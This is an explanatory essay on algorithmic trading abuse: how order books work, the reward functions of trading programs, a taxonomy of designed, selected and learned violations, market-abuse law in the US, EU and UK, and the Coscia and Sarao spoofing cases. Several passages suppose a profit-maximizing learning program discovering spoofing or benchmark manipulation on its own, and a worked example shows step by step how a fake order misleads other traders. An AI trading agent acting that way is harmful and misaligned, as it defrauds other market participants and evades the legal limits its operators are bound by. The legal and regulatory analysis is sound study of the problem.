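# Automated trading violations: which were designed, which emerged from optimization, and what constrains them

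## What is a trading algorithm told to do, and which rules is it not told?

Algorithmic trading uses computer programs to choose and send orders to buy and sell shares, futures and other financial instruments. These programs now do much of the work that clerks and floor traders once did. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) reports that high-frequency firms, which trade at extreme speed, had taken over market making on most trading venues by the late 2000s. The people who build a trading program give it a goal, usually to make money or to trade cheaply, but they are still bound by the law on market abuse. When an automated trader breaks that law, a person may have written the forbidden behaviour into the code, a fault may have caused it, or the program may have arrived at it while searching for profit, without anyone asking for it. Telling these cases apart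 requires some knowledge of how an exchange works and exactly what the program maximizes.

### The order book

Most exchanges use an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell, ranked by price. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price or better, and it waits in the book until the exchange matches it or its owner cancels it. A market order trades at once against the best offers on the other side. The highest waiting buy price is the bid, the lowest waiting sell price is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. The mid-price is halfway between the bid and the ask.

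*Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) illustrates the mechanics with a small order book. Prices move in steps of one, and quantities are in lots, the smallest tradable unit.

| Price | Lots for sale | Lots wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | 6 | |
| 102 | 5 | |
| 101 | 2 | |
| 100 | | 3 |
| 99 | | 4 |
| 98 | | 6 |

Suppose a market order to buy four lots arrives. It takes the two lots at 101 and two of the five at 102, so the buyer pays 101.5 on average. The ask is now 102, and the mid-price has risen from 100.5 to 101. That change is market impact, the price movement that a trader's own orders and trades cause.

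A market order is certain to trade. A limit order may get a better price, as *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) explains, but it may never trade. Its chances of trading depend on its place in the queue. Under the most common system, which *Limit Order Books* (2010) calls price-time priority, orders with better prices trade first, and among orders at the same price, the oldest trades first. A new order to buy at 99 would therefore wait behind seven lots.

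The owner of a limit order can cancel it at any time before it trades, and may have honest reasons to do so. *Order flow and price formation* (2021) gives the obvious one, that the price has moved against the order.

Two jobs account for much of what programs do with these tools. A market maker posts offers to buy and to sell, aiming to buy at 100 and sell at 101 repeatedly, while avoiding a large holding (its inventory) in case the price moves. An execution program carries out a large order for someone else, such as a pension fund that has decided to sell. It spreads the order over time, because trading it all at once would use up the best prices in the book and fill the rest at worse and worse ones.

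### Fixed rules, tuned rules and learned policies

The simplest programs follow rules that people wrote. A time-weighted average price program, a standard tool at banks and hedge funds, cuts a large order into equal pieces and posts one at each time step. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, which reports a 2022 investigation by the Dutch market regulator AFM, gives the example of a program that buys whenever a price has risen more than 1% in ten seconds, because experienced traders agree that the price will keep rising.

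In a tuned program, people write the rule, but the numbers in it come from data. In the AFM's example, the program buys when a price rise is likely, as before, but a statistical model that weighs a thousand market measurements replaces the 1% threshold. The programmer still decides which actions the program can take. The surveyed high-frequency firms worked this way. Between 80% and 100% of their equity and futures algorithms had some machine-learning component, which usually predicted a price.

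Reinforcement learning also leaves the choice of action to the program. The program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, and actions that tended to precede a high reward become more frequent. The programmer specifies the reward and the available actions, but doesn't know beforehand which action the trained program will take in a given state of the market. One action the AFM gives as an example is cancelling an order.

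The AFM found no reinforcement learning in its sample, which was small, Dutch and four years old, though most of the firms thought the technique promising. *AI in Trading* (2026), published in February by the industry standards body FMSB, still called the use of more advanced AI in financial markets "relatively nascent". AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), published in April, describes AI as reshaping every stage of trading, but that claim covers much more than learned policies placing orders.

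What a trading program can learn also depends on where it is trained. Many researchers train on recorded prices, which can't react to the program's orders. Cheridito and Weiss point out that such data can show the direct cost of using up the available orders in the book, but not how other traders would have adjusted to the program's orders. A program trained this way cannot learn that a large order attracts other traders or scares them off. To learn that, it needs a live market or a simulated one with traders who respond.

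### Three objectives

The EU's securities authority, ESMA, defines a trading strategy as decision logic that autonomously pursues "a defined trading objective", according to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary of ESMA guidance by the law firm CMS. Researchers publish such objectives in full.

The plainest is profit. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026) rewards its program with realized gains, which amounts to

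reward = Σ (sale price − purchase price) × quantity

over completed trades. The same paper also tests a training penalty for high inventory and low cash, and the program with the penalty earned more.

Execution programs usually minimize cost against a benchmark price. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) uses the standard measure, implementation shortfall:

IS = S₀q₀ − Σ Sₜvₜ

Here S₀ is the price at the start, q₀ the quantity to sell, and vₜ the quantity sold in period t at price Sₜ. The formula compares the holding's value at the start with the proceeds from selling it. Selling five lots at once into the book above brings in 3 × 100 + 2 × 99 = 498. Cheridito and Weiss measure from the opening bid, which values the holding at 5 × 100 = 500, so the shortfall is 2.

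For market makers the usual objective is profit minus a penalty for inventory. Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward for one time step as

r = (1/M) × [cash flow + (Q′p′ − Qp) − γ|Q′|]

where Q and Q′ are the inventory before and after the step, p and p′ the mid-prices, M the number of lots the program may have in play, and γ the weight of the penalty. Say its offer to buy two lots at 100 fills and the mid-price rises to 101. Cash falls by 200, the inventory is worth 202, and with γ at 0.1 the penalty is 0.2. The bracket comes to 1.8. *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026) has a close relative, the change in wealth at prices the market is actually quoting, again minus an inventory penalty.

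These formulas have symbols for prices, quantities, cash and inventory, but none for the rules of market-abuse law. Their penalties protect the firm from its own risk. The limits that designers add around the objective also address that risk and not market-abuse law. Cheridito and Weiss cap order sizes and the final position. A review, *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), calls for hard controls on completion, credit and price. Its list of what an execution test should report includes shortfall and rejected orders, but nothing about abuse.

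In the market-making objective, Cheridito and Weiss use the last mid-price to value any inventory that the position limit lets the program keep at the end of the period. A program still holding stock then scores better if that price is higher, whether news or the program's own orders raised it.

These examples come from research because trading firms keep their algorithms' objectives secret. A firm's full system will have checks that a paper leaves out, but commercial algorithms probably give profit at least as much weight as the research versions do.

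### The rules outside the objective

Five kinds of abuse recur. Spoofing is placing orders one intends to cancel before they trade, to mislead others about supply or demand. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) describes the typical pattern as large or multiple orders on one side of the order book, often away from the best price, that help the trader deal on the other side. Marking the close is trading heavily near the end of the session to move the closing price. Margin calculations and derivative payouts can depend on that price, so moving it slightly may be worth far more than it costs.

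A wash trade transfers no real ownership or risk, because one party, or a group acting together, is both buyer and seller. It makes a market look busier than it is. Benchmark manipulation distorts a published reference figure, such as an interest rate, on which other contracts depend. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation (2024) covers false inputs to the figure and any other behaviour that manipulates its calculation. Insider trading is dealing on precise, non-public information that would probably move the price significantly if it were made public. In the EU, it also includes cancelling an earlier order because of such information.

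Both exchanges and public authorities make and enforce these rules. CME, the Chicago futures exchange, has developed its own rules against disruptive trading, according to The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares and other securities, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body, oversees brokers. All three bring civil cases over spoofing, and the Department of Justice brings criminal ones, according to King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*. In the EU, national authorities such as the AFM supervise firms day to day, with non-binding guidance from ESMA. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies a version of the EU regulation that Parliament kept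 after Brexit. India's regulator is the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI).

### What a cancelled order does

The order book above has 13 lots waiting on each side. A trader with two lots to sell could sell them immediately at 100. Instead she offers them at 101, behind the two lots already there, and then enters an order to buy 20 lots at 99. She doesn't want those 20 lots and is unlikely to get them, since other people would first have to sell seven lots to the buyers ahead of her.

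The visible book now has 33 lots to buy and 15 to sell. A common measure of imbalance, buy volume minus sell volume divided by the total, has risen from −0.07 to 0.375. Cheridito and Weiss explain that more volume on the buying side makes the next price movement more likely to be upward. Order-book imbalance was among the usual inputs to the price predictions of the firms in the AFM's survey. So their programs, or programs like them, predict a rise and buy all four lots at 101, including hers. She then cancels the order for 20.

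She has made one point more per lot than she would have from an honest immediate sale. The buyers have paid 101 per lot, and nobody now bids more than 100. The trick also works in reverse. Milbank's *The law surrounding spoofing in the derivatives and securities markets* describes sell orders stacked above the ask, which lead others to lower their own asks so that the trader can buy more cheaply. The trick carries some risk, because if a large seller had turned up before she cancelled, she would have bought up to 20 lots at 99.

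### Unstated rules

If Cheridito and Weiss's market-making program traded in her place, its reward would include the extra point per lot. Its inputs include the volumes in the book and the flow of new and cancelled orders, and its permitted actions include placing limit orders at several prices and cancelling them. The ban on spoofing is public, in the U.S. Code's *Prohibited transactions*, but it is not part of the program's inputs, permitted actions or reward.

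An unstated rule binds the trader in law or exchange regulation but appears nowhere in the program's objective or constraints. An optimizer gives up profit to follow a rule only if breaking it lowers the optimizer's score or is outside its permitted actions. The AFM therefore argued that if manipulating other programs is possible and profitable, there is no reason to assume in advance that a reinforcement learning program that maximizes profit will not learn to do it. The regulator thought this likely, and the firms themselves saw a substantial risk if someone applied the technique naively. They did not see the same danger in programs that only predict prices and act by hard-coded rules. That seems right, although false orders can fool such programs.

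Adding a penalty for the violation to the algorithm's objective looks feasible for wash trades between a firm's own accounts, since the firm knows who is on both sides. It is harder for spoofing, because the American statute defines spoofing by the intent to cancel, and the order book doesn't record intent. A flat penalty on cancellations would punish ordinary market making along with the abuse, since any market maker must cancel old orders to move them, as Cheridito and Weiss's program does. The European Commission lists a high ratio of cancelled orders only as an indicator of manipulation.

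The firm may also act as a second optimizer. Its staff try out strategies, keep the profitable ones and drop the rest, so the firm is searching for profit even when each program only follows fixed rules. The staff need not know why a strategy works. The AFM observed that a firm can add a measurement to its model because it improves predictions, without understanding the reason, and that most of the firms were not much concerned about being unable to explain their models. They preferred to judge an algorithm by its orders and trades. A strategy with a forbidden effect could survive this selection for years if it made money and nobody asked how, even though the staff, unlike the program, can read the law.

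## How can a designed violation be told from one that emerged?

Two trading programs can send an exchange exactly the same orders, one because a trader asked for them and the other because optimizing for profit led to them. An investigator can't tell these cases apart from the exchange's records, and has to examine how people at the firm built the program and how they reacted to what it did.

### Four origins

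In a designed violation, a person specified the forbidden behaviour and had it coded. A selected violation arises when people, or a search over a program's settings, keep whatever is profitable without anyone specifying the forbidden effect. In a learned violation, a learning algorithm found the forbidden behaviour by itself while maximizing its reward. A fault is behaviour that the designer did not specify and the objective did not reward, such as the result of a software bug or a mistyped order.

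Selected and learned violations both emerge from optimization, but they leave different evidence. With a selected violation, someone reading the rule beforehand could have seen every possible behaviour, whereas a learning algorithm may settle on a sequence of actions that nobody had imagined.

These labels describe a violation's origin, not blame. A fault can do more damage than a designed violation, and a firm that discovers a learned violation and leaves it running may deserve the same penalty as a firm that ordered one. The right label can also change over time. A bug that happens to make money starts as a fault, but if staff notice the profit and leave the bug in place, it persists through selection.

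### The evidence inside the firm

Specifications and messages are the most direct evidence. *Artificial Intent* (Starkweather and Nelken, 2019) describes how prosecutors used them against Michael Coscia, the defendant in the first US federal criminal case for spoofing, relying on testimony from Coscia and his programmer about the program's design. Coscia had given his instructions as if-then rules, which the programmer turned into code. The code of such a program is also evidence, because each condition in it carries out a decision somebody made.

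Source code reveals much less about a trained neural network. It shows the reward, the inputs and the permitted actions, but the behaviour depends on numerical weights set by training rather than by a programmer. As Starkweather and Nelken point out, even the developers may not know why such a network produced a given output. An investigator would need the training data and would have to run the saved versions of the program.

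The list of permitted actions is often more important than the learning method in telling the two apart. Suppose one permitted action is a ready-made routine that places five large orders on one side of the book and cancels them once a small order on the other side trades. Whoever wrote that routine designed the manipulation, even if a learning algorithm decides when to use it. If the program can only place and cancel single orders, as Cheridito and Weiss's market maker does, it has to assemble the pattern itself.

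Records of parameter searches show which settings the firm tried and how each one scored. If the search included orders 20 times larger than the firm ever wanted to trade, whoever set that limit should be able to explain why. It also matters whether the trials ran live or as backtests, because backtests use recorded prices that can't react to the program's orders. If a spoofing-like setting scored best only in backtests, deception probably wasn't the reason.

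Knowing what a system was optimized for helps to tell whether its behaviour came from optimization or from a fault. Behaviour that lost money from the first minute is unlikely to have come from optimizing for profit, though it could still be a failed design.

Finally, the staff's response once they saw the behaviour is mostly evidence of what they knew, but it can also help show whether a violation was designed or emerged. If they write the pattern into the next version of the program as a fixed rule, that version's violations are designed.

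Missing documents are weak evidence that a violation wasn't designed, because people who plan to break the law may avoid writing it down. Rerunning the optimization from the same starting point is a better test. If it never produces the forbidden pattern, someone may have put it there.

### A short test

Four questions, taken in order, sort most cases.

1. Before the behaviour first appeared, did anyone describe it or code it, including as a ready-made action? If so, the violation was designed.
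2. If not, did it appear or survive because it raised the score that the program or its owners were maximizing? If it did not, it was a fault.
3. If it did, what made the choice? If people or a search compared versions of a rule that people had written, the violation was selected. If a learning algorithm worked out the actions, it was learned.
4. When did someone at the firm understand the behaviour, and what did they do next? The answer rarely changes the origin, but a good deal of legal liability depends on it.

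The second question, whether the payoff produced the behaviour, is the hardest because a behaviour can be profitable by coincidence. The clearest test is to repeat the search or training without the payoff from the forbidden effect. If the behaviour disappears, the payoff produced it. This is feasible in a simulated market but nearly impossible in a live one, where nobody can switch off other traders' reactions.

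### An invented case

Suppose a firm makes markets in wheat futures. Its programmers write a rule that keeps a small order near the best price and further orders at more distant prices. After any trade, the rule cancels the distant orders and starts again. In the specification, the programmers honestly explain that distant orders hold a place in the queue and that cancelling them stops the firm from accumulating more wheat than it wants.

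The programmers let a search choose three settings for when the program has wheat to sell: the size of the distant buy orders, the size of the distant sell orders, and the delay before cancelling. The search tries combinations in live trading for six weeks and keeps the most profitable. That version offers two lots for sale, places orders to buy 40 lots at lower prices, and cancels those orders within five milliseconds of selling the two. In the search log, profit per lot rises steadily with the size of the buy orders, which are almost never filled.

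The violation doesn't look designed, because no document describes misleading anyone and no person chose the number 40. A sceptic would still ask why the search could go as high as 40 if the firm never wanted to hold more than ten lots. An email saying that 40 "should look like real demand" would be evidence that someone meant to mislead.

An investigator can answer the second question from the log. Orders that never trade can't earn anything directly, so if profit rises with their size, the most likely reason is that other traders react to them. That rules out a fault. This is a selected violation, because the search chose among versions of a rule that people had written.

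Small changes in the facts would change how the case is classified. If the firm had given a reinforcement-learning program only the ability to place and cancel orders, and the program had arrived at the same pattern, the violation would be learned. If a programmer had typed 40 instead of 4 and the firm had lost money on unwanted wheat, the case would be a fault.

In the eighth week, an analyst writes to a colleague that the firm's sell orders fill just after it displays large buy orders, and adds, "Leave it alone." The program runs for two more months. The violation still emerged from optimization, but the firm now knows about it.

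### Intent and recklessness in American law

How much that message matters depends on the rule. The American statute on disruptive trading in futures contracts contains three prohibitions, each with a different standard for the trader's state of mind. The CFTC's guidance, *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), explains what the agency must show for each. The table adds the other relevant rules.

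| Rule | Key words | Mental state |
|---|---|---|
| US futures, ignoring better prices | "violates bids or offers" | None |
| US futures, closing period | "intentional or reckless disregard" | At least recklessness |
| US futures, spoofing | "intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution" | Intent |
| US securities, Section 10(b) | "manipulative or deceptive device" | Intent, or severe recklessness |
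| EU and UK, misleading orders | "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" | None |
| US futures, Regulation 166.3 | "diligently supervise" | None, but a lapse in supervision |

A trader violates an offer by paying more than the lowest price at which someone is offering to sell. This is an offence whatever the trader meant, although the CFTC says it doesn't intend to pursue someone who does it once, purely by accident. An offence in the closing period requires at least recklessness, which means departing so far from ordinary care that it is hard to believe the trader was unaware of what they were doing.

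Spoofing has the strictest intent standard. The CFTC requires intent "beyond recklessness", so reckless trading is not enough. Several trade groups asked the agency to require intent to manipulate or mislead, but it refused because the statute mentions only intent to cancel. A single order can break the rule, but canceling an order that was part of a real attempt to trade does not. To distinguish spoofing from legitimate cancellation, the agency looks at the market context and the person's pattern of trading, including how often the orders fill.

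The specification of a designed spoofing program shows an intent to cancel orders before they are filled. The wheat firm is harder to prosecute for what it did in the first seven weeks. Its programmers wrote the cancellation rule for orders they were willing to have filled, and they would claim the protection for honest cancellations. After the analyst's message, people at the firm kept sending 40-lot orders that they knew the program would withdraw and that served mainly to attract buyers, which is much closer to what the statute forbids. In the version with a learning algorithm, nobody wrote the cancellation rule, so before the message there may be no human intention to cancel.

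American authorities can also use rules that cover recklessness. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, the main anti-fraud provision for shares, requires scienter, a culpable state of mind. The appeal courts that the CFTC quotes accept recklessness as scienter if the defendant knew of the danger of misleading others or if it was too obvious to miss. Futures law has a comparable ban on reckless, fraud-based manipulation, which *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?* (Scopino, 2016) lists separately from the ban on disruptive trading. Exchanges have similar rules. CME's Rule 575, which Starkweather and Nelken reproduce, requires intent for spoofing but also forbids messages sent with "reckless disregard" for their effect on orderly trading.

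A firm that let a profit-maximizing learning program place and cancel orders without checking the result might avoid liability under the spoofing statute but still face a charge of recklessness. Every published warning makes that charge easier to bring, and after the AFM's report, firms can hardly claim they could not have foreseen the danger. A firm that seriously tested its program but missed the spoofing-like pattern has a good defence.

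Lawyers writing recently still expect intent to be hard to prove. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) discusses the difficulty of establishing an intent to deceive, under Section 10(b) or the wire fraud statute, when an algorithm developed the manipulative pattern itself. The difficulty is greatest in criminal law. Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, note that a guilty mind usually separates criminal from innocent conduct, and suggest that prosecutors may turn to civil statutes instead.

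### Rules about effects and rules about supervision

In European law, the test for manipulation starts with the order's effect. Under Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a person manipulates the market by placing an order that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. The article expressly mentions algorithmic and high-frequency strategies, and Britain kept the same wording. To avoid liability, the trader must show that they had legitimate reasons for the order and that it followed a market practice the regulator has formally accepted.

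Under this rule, the wheat firm is exposed to liability from the first 40-lot order. An authority would need to show that the orders were likely to mislead others, and the order records and search log would provide much of the evidence. The programmers' intent would affect the size of the penalty more than the finding of a violation. This part of the definition applies whether a person, a search or a learning algorithm chose the number 40.

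Not all European law works this way. Supplying false figures for a benchmark counts as manipulation only if the person knew, or ought to have known, that the figures were false. The EU's directive on criminal penalties doesn't require member states to criminalize manipulation unless it is serious and intentional. Peterson and Nolette's difficulty would therefore arise in a European criminal court too.

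Supervision rules also avoid the question of intent, because a firm can break them without anyone wanting to manipulate anything. The CFTC's Regulation 166.3 requires registered firms to diligently supervise how their staff and agents handle trading accounts and other business. For the wheat firm, the relevant facts would be that it let an automated search experiment on a live market for six weeks, and that apparently nobody asked why enormous orders kept appearing and vanishing. Separate rules require automatic checks on orders.

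The charge applies only to registered firms, and a firm that trades only its own money often does not need to register. The rule also penalizes poor supervision, not the manipulation itself. A firm that supervised its program well has not broken the rule if a learned violation still occurred, however much other traders lost.

### Whose mind counts? *Quoine v B2C2*

Courts in Singapore have had to decide whose knowledge matters when two programs trade with each other and no person is watching. The dispute was about contract law, not market abuse, but the judges faced the same difficulty of applying a legal rule about a state of mind to such a trade.

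Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main market maker, responsible for about 98% of market-making trades. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update its quoting program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped posting new orders to trade Ethereum for Bitcoin, and the order book thinned out over the next few days. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated that two customers who had borrowed Ethereum no longer had enough collateral, and it automatically bought Ethereum on their behalf at the best available price.

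The offers it found came from B2C2, a trading firm whose program had offered to sell Ethereum for 10 Bitcoin each, some 250 times the going rate of about 0.04. B2C2 received about 3,092 Bitcoin for 309 Ethereum. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written almost all of its software. The program calculated its prices from the best 20 orders in the book and would stop if it found none. Boonen gave it a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin to keep it running and protect B2C2 if something extraordinary happened. Quoine argued that its customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 had set out to profit from such mistakes. In Singapore, as in England, a contract can fail if one side made a fundamental mistake about its terms and the other side knew about it.

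The Singapore International Commercial Court (2019) compared trading software to a kitchen blender, which has no purposes of its own and runs for the cook's reasons. The reasons for a software trade are likewise the programmer's, as they stood when he wrote the relevant code. The judge found this the most troubling part of the case, but accepted that when the programmer, Boonen, chose the price, he did not believe that only a mistaken trader would ever pay it.

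B2C2 won again on this point in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). The majority widened the period in which knowledge counts to run from the writing of the code until the trade. Otherwise, someone could discover after launch that a program was profiting from other people's mistakes, let it continue, and avoid liability because the code was written innocently. The majority also held that it is enough for a programmer to foresee the type of mistake and design the program to exploit it, without foreseeing the particular mistake.

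In the wheat firm's case, the wider period would include the analyst's message. The test also works well for designed violations, but it is harder to apply to learning programs. Both courts limited their reasoning to "deterministic" programs, and the trial judge expressly left open the question of artificial intelligence with "a mind of its own".

The Singapore Court of Appeal defined a deterministic program as one that always gives the same output for the same input, and then explained that such a program does only what its programmer told it to do. These are two different ideas, though both were true of Boonen's software. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on the decision's consequences, explains that each step in such a program traces back to a decision by the programmer. A neural network whose training has ended can also give the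 same output every time, but its individual steps do not trace back to anyone's decision. It would meet the court's definition, but its programmer might have no idea why it showed 40 lots, which would defeat the definition's purpose.

The majority's point about types of mistake might keep the test workable, because a programmer who rewards profit and permits cancellations can foresee manipulation in general without foreseeing the specific pattern. But the test also requires the programmer to have designed the program to exploit the mistake, and rewarding profit falls far short of that.

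Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have relied on what people thought when they saw the trades. Boonen's first reaction the next morning was to send an email with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Since both sides recognized at once that something had gone badly wrong, and nobody argued that undoing the trades would harm outsiders, Mance would have allowed Quoine to cancel them. His approach doesn't depend on what a programmer foresaw, so it would work just as well if B2C2's program had been a trained network. A court could use it to undo a trade, but not as a ground for punishing one.

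### Does manipulation law need to change?

Scopino, a CFTC lawyer writing in a personal capacity, saw early that many of the agency's civil claims require proof of a culpable mental state, while programs were already placing futures trades without specific human direction. The last part of the article applies the duty to supervise in Regulation 166.3, first to the employees who set up, monitor and maintain electronic trading platforms, and then to trading that the automated systems themselves direct. This approach does not require a new statute or a theory of machine intent.

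Azzutti and Stiehl are more pessimistic in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*. Summarizing a paper they wrote with Wolf-Georg Ringe, they argue that self-learning trading programs could discover old and new forms of abuse without instruction, and that liability based on intent and causation could then "cease to function". Their claim about intent seems too strong for Europe, where the rule on misleading signals doesn't depend on intent. Causation also looks manageable when only one firm is involved, because the exchange knows who sent an order and what happened next, even if the program is too opaque to reveal the reason for it. Causation becomes difficult to establish when several firms' programs together produce an effect that none would have produced alone.

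In the United States, *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation* (Rauterberg, 2025) calls the problem "serious and imminent". This judgement rests on a series of studies, including a University of Michigan experiment in which a program learned to manipulate a benchmark. The studies partly inspired a draft federal bill, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act. Rauterberg makes the fuller legal argument with Barr, Shearer and Wellman in *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, which favours defining manipulation by conduct and earlier supervision.

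A conduct-based definition might, for example, forbid repeatedly placing large orders on one side of the market and cancelling them as soon as a small order on the other side trades. Prosecutors could prove this conduct from the order book alone, and the wheat firm would be liable whichever of the four origins applied.

The main objection to defining violations without intent predates the worry about AI. When the CFTC was drafting its guidance, the Futures Industry Association complained that without a requirement of manipulative intent, many legitimate practices would be "objectively indistinguishable" from forbidden ones. It gave the example of a trader who places a larger order than necessary to be sure of covering a risk, and cancels the rest once enough of it has filled. Intent separates that trader from a spoofer, so a definition without it needs another way to tell them apart. Europe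 uses the trader's legitimate reasons, but a firm with an opaque program may be unable to give any, even if the program did nothing wrong. A numerical threshold would be clearer, but an optimizer can trade around it. For example, if the law forbade cancelling an order within 100 milliseconds, a program with that limit among its constraints might learn to wait 101.

Others could reply that existing law already covers most of these cases. Effect-based rules in Europe cover misleading orders, and American authorities can charge recklessness or poor supervision. Azzutti and Stiehl unintentionally support this reply by observing that trading algorithms must already be predictable, controllable and explainable, at least on paper, so a firm that runs a program it cannot explain may be in breach before the program manipulates anything.

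The reply is largely right for European civil cases but weaker for American ones. The American spoofing statute does not cover a firm that neither wanted the pattern nor noticed it, and charges of recklessness or poor supervision reach such a firm only if it was also careless. Whether a careful firm should be penalized for a violation its program learned is a question of policy. Penalizing it would give every firm a reason to search its own programs for manipulation, but would also punish some firms that had searched. One compromise would be to take away the profit in every case and impose penalties only for carelessness or worse. Few people would want to extend criminal law to imprison people for patterns they could not have known about.

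In mid-2026, American lawyers were still describing the problem as unsolved. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) observes that manipulation doctrine has always assumed an actor who means to mislead the market, and that AI agents directly threaten this assumption. The same month, according to Sandmark's *US Lawmakers Push SEC for Answers as AI Trading Moves into Retail* (2026), Representatives Bill Foster and Brad Sherman asked the SEC's chair who is responsible when an AI agent trading for an ordinary investor makes manipulative trades, and whether Congress needs to legislate. The argument from supervision is weakest in this case, because the investor wrote no code, has no search log to read and has no professional duty to supervise anyone, and the company that trained the agent may not be a registered trading firm.

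## Which violations were written into the code on purpose?

Violations are easiest to classify when someone asked for the forbidden behaviour and a programmer built it. American authorities have won or settled several such cases. Trading records showed that something was wrong, but the best proof that the behaviour was designed came from testimony, emails and recorded calls.

The cases differ in how much of the scheme the software carried out. Michael Coscia's programs ran a complete spoofing cycle by themselves, while the software at Optiver, a Dutch trading firm, helped people carry out their own manipulative plan. Athena Capital Research is the hardest case to classify. It began with a lawful strategy and adjusted it until the strategy moved closing prices.

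### Michael Coscia's decoy orders

Coscia traded futures through his own firm, Panther Energy Trading. He commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, from the programmer Jeremiah Park. Park testified that Coscia had asked for programs that would act "like a decoy", with large orders "used to pump [the] market", according to Judge Kenneth Ripple's judgment on Coscia's appeal, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017). Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted other traders' algorithms to react.

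The programs ran for about ten weeks from August 2011. They placed a small order that Coscia wanted filled and much larger orders on the other side of the order book. The trial evidence included one round of trading in copper futures. The prices are in the exchange's notation, where five units make one tick, the smallest price step.

| Stage | Small order | Large orders on the other side |
|---|---|---|
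| Sell high | Sell 5 contracts at 32755 | Buy at 32740, then 32745, then 32750 |
| Buy back lower | Buy 5 contracts at 32750 | Sell 184 contracts in total, at 32770, then 32765 |

The small sell order was priced above the market. The programs placed large buy orders at prices rising towards it, and the five contracts sold at 32755. The programs then did the reverse, using large sell orders to buy five contracts back one tick lower, and immediately cancelled those orders. The whole sequence took about two-thirds of a second.

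A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds of metal, so one tick on five contracts is worth only $62.50. The scheme paid because the programs repeated it tens of thousands of times, placing more than 450,000 large orders and earning Coscia $1.4 million. The large orders exposed him to as much as $50 million at a time, so he needed to withdraw them before anyone accepted them.

Park had programmed the large orders to be cancelled if a time limit (usually milliseconds) expired, if one of them started to fill, or if the small order filled completely. An honest market maker might well use a time limit, and might even withdraw after a partial fill for fear that the other side knew something. But Coscia's small orders had no such protection. When the CFTC's lawyers asked him why, he said, "That's just how it was programmed." At trial he added that the small orders carried less risk.

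The order records fit Park's account. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of Coscia's small orders were filled, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, while other traders' ratios ranged from 0.9 to 2.6. Coscia used two order sizes with two different cancellation rates, and a compliance director at another exchange where he used the programs testified that traders normally use one size with one rate.

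The figures alone don't prove design, since a learning algorithm could in principle have produced the same ones, but Park's testimony does. Coscia's own explanation starts out like the history of a selected violation. He said he had watched the screen and noticed that more trading took place when one side of the market was larger than the other. He then specified the lopsided orders and the conditions for withdrawing them himself. If he had let a search choose the order sizes and cancellation rules, he would have been close to the position of the invented wheat firm.

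Coscia and Panther settled a civil case with the CFTC in 2013, paying a $1.4 million penalty and giving up the $1.4 million in profit. Federal prosecutors indicted Coscia the following year. After a seven-day trial, a jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud in 2015, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

On appeal, Coscia argued that the spoofing law was too vague, since high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and nothing tangible separated his intentions from theirs. Ripple replied that the statute covers only people who intend to cancel an order when they place it, and that the cancellation rules clearly showed this intent. Coscia also argued that his orders were real, because anyone could trade against them and many did. The court held that he had deceived others by creating a false impression of market movement. Other firms had reacted to it and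 lost money. In court, traders described losses ranging from $480 in 400 milliseconds at Citadel to "low hundreds of thousands of dollars", an estimate by the head of XTX Markets.

### Navinder Sarao and his programmer

Navinder Sarao traded futures on the S&P 500 share index from London. US prosecutors accused him of helping to cause the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. By 2017, federal prosecutors had brought at least two spoofing cases besides Coscia's, including Sarao's, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Cleary Gottlieb Discusses Federal Spoofing Conviction* (2017).

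Sarao had a commercial trading program modified, asking in 2009 for a function that would cancel an order if the market came close to it. The modified software placed several large sell orders at different prices, all a few ticks above the best offer. It moved the orders whenever the market moved, so they stayed visible but were unlikely to be filled. Sarao could then sell, wait for the apparent supply to push the price down, and buy back at a lower price.

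On the day of the crash, the software kept roughly $170 million to $200 million of these sell orders in the book for more than two hours and changed them over 19,000 times. Sarao made about $879,000 that day. He switched the software off minutes before the steepest part of the fall, which weakens the claim that his orders caused it. Either way, the software is evidence that the violation was designed, because someone who wanted to sell would have no use for a program that kept his orders away from buyers.

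Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016. He agreed to pay $38.6 million in the CFTC's civil case. He cooperated with prosecutors, and in January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement and the four months he had already spent in a British jail.

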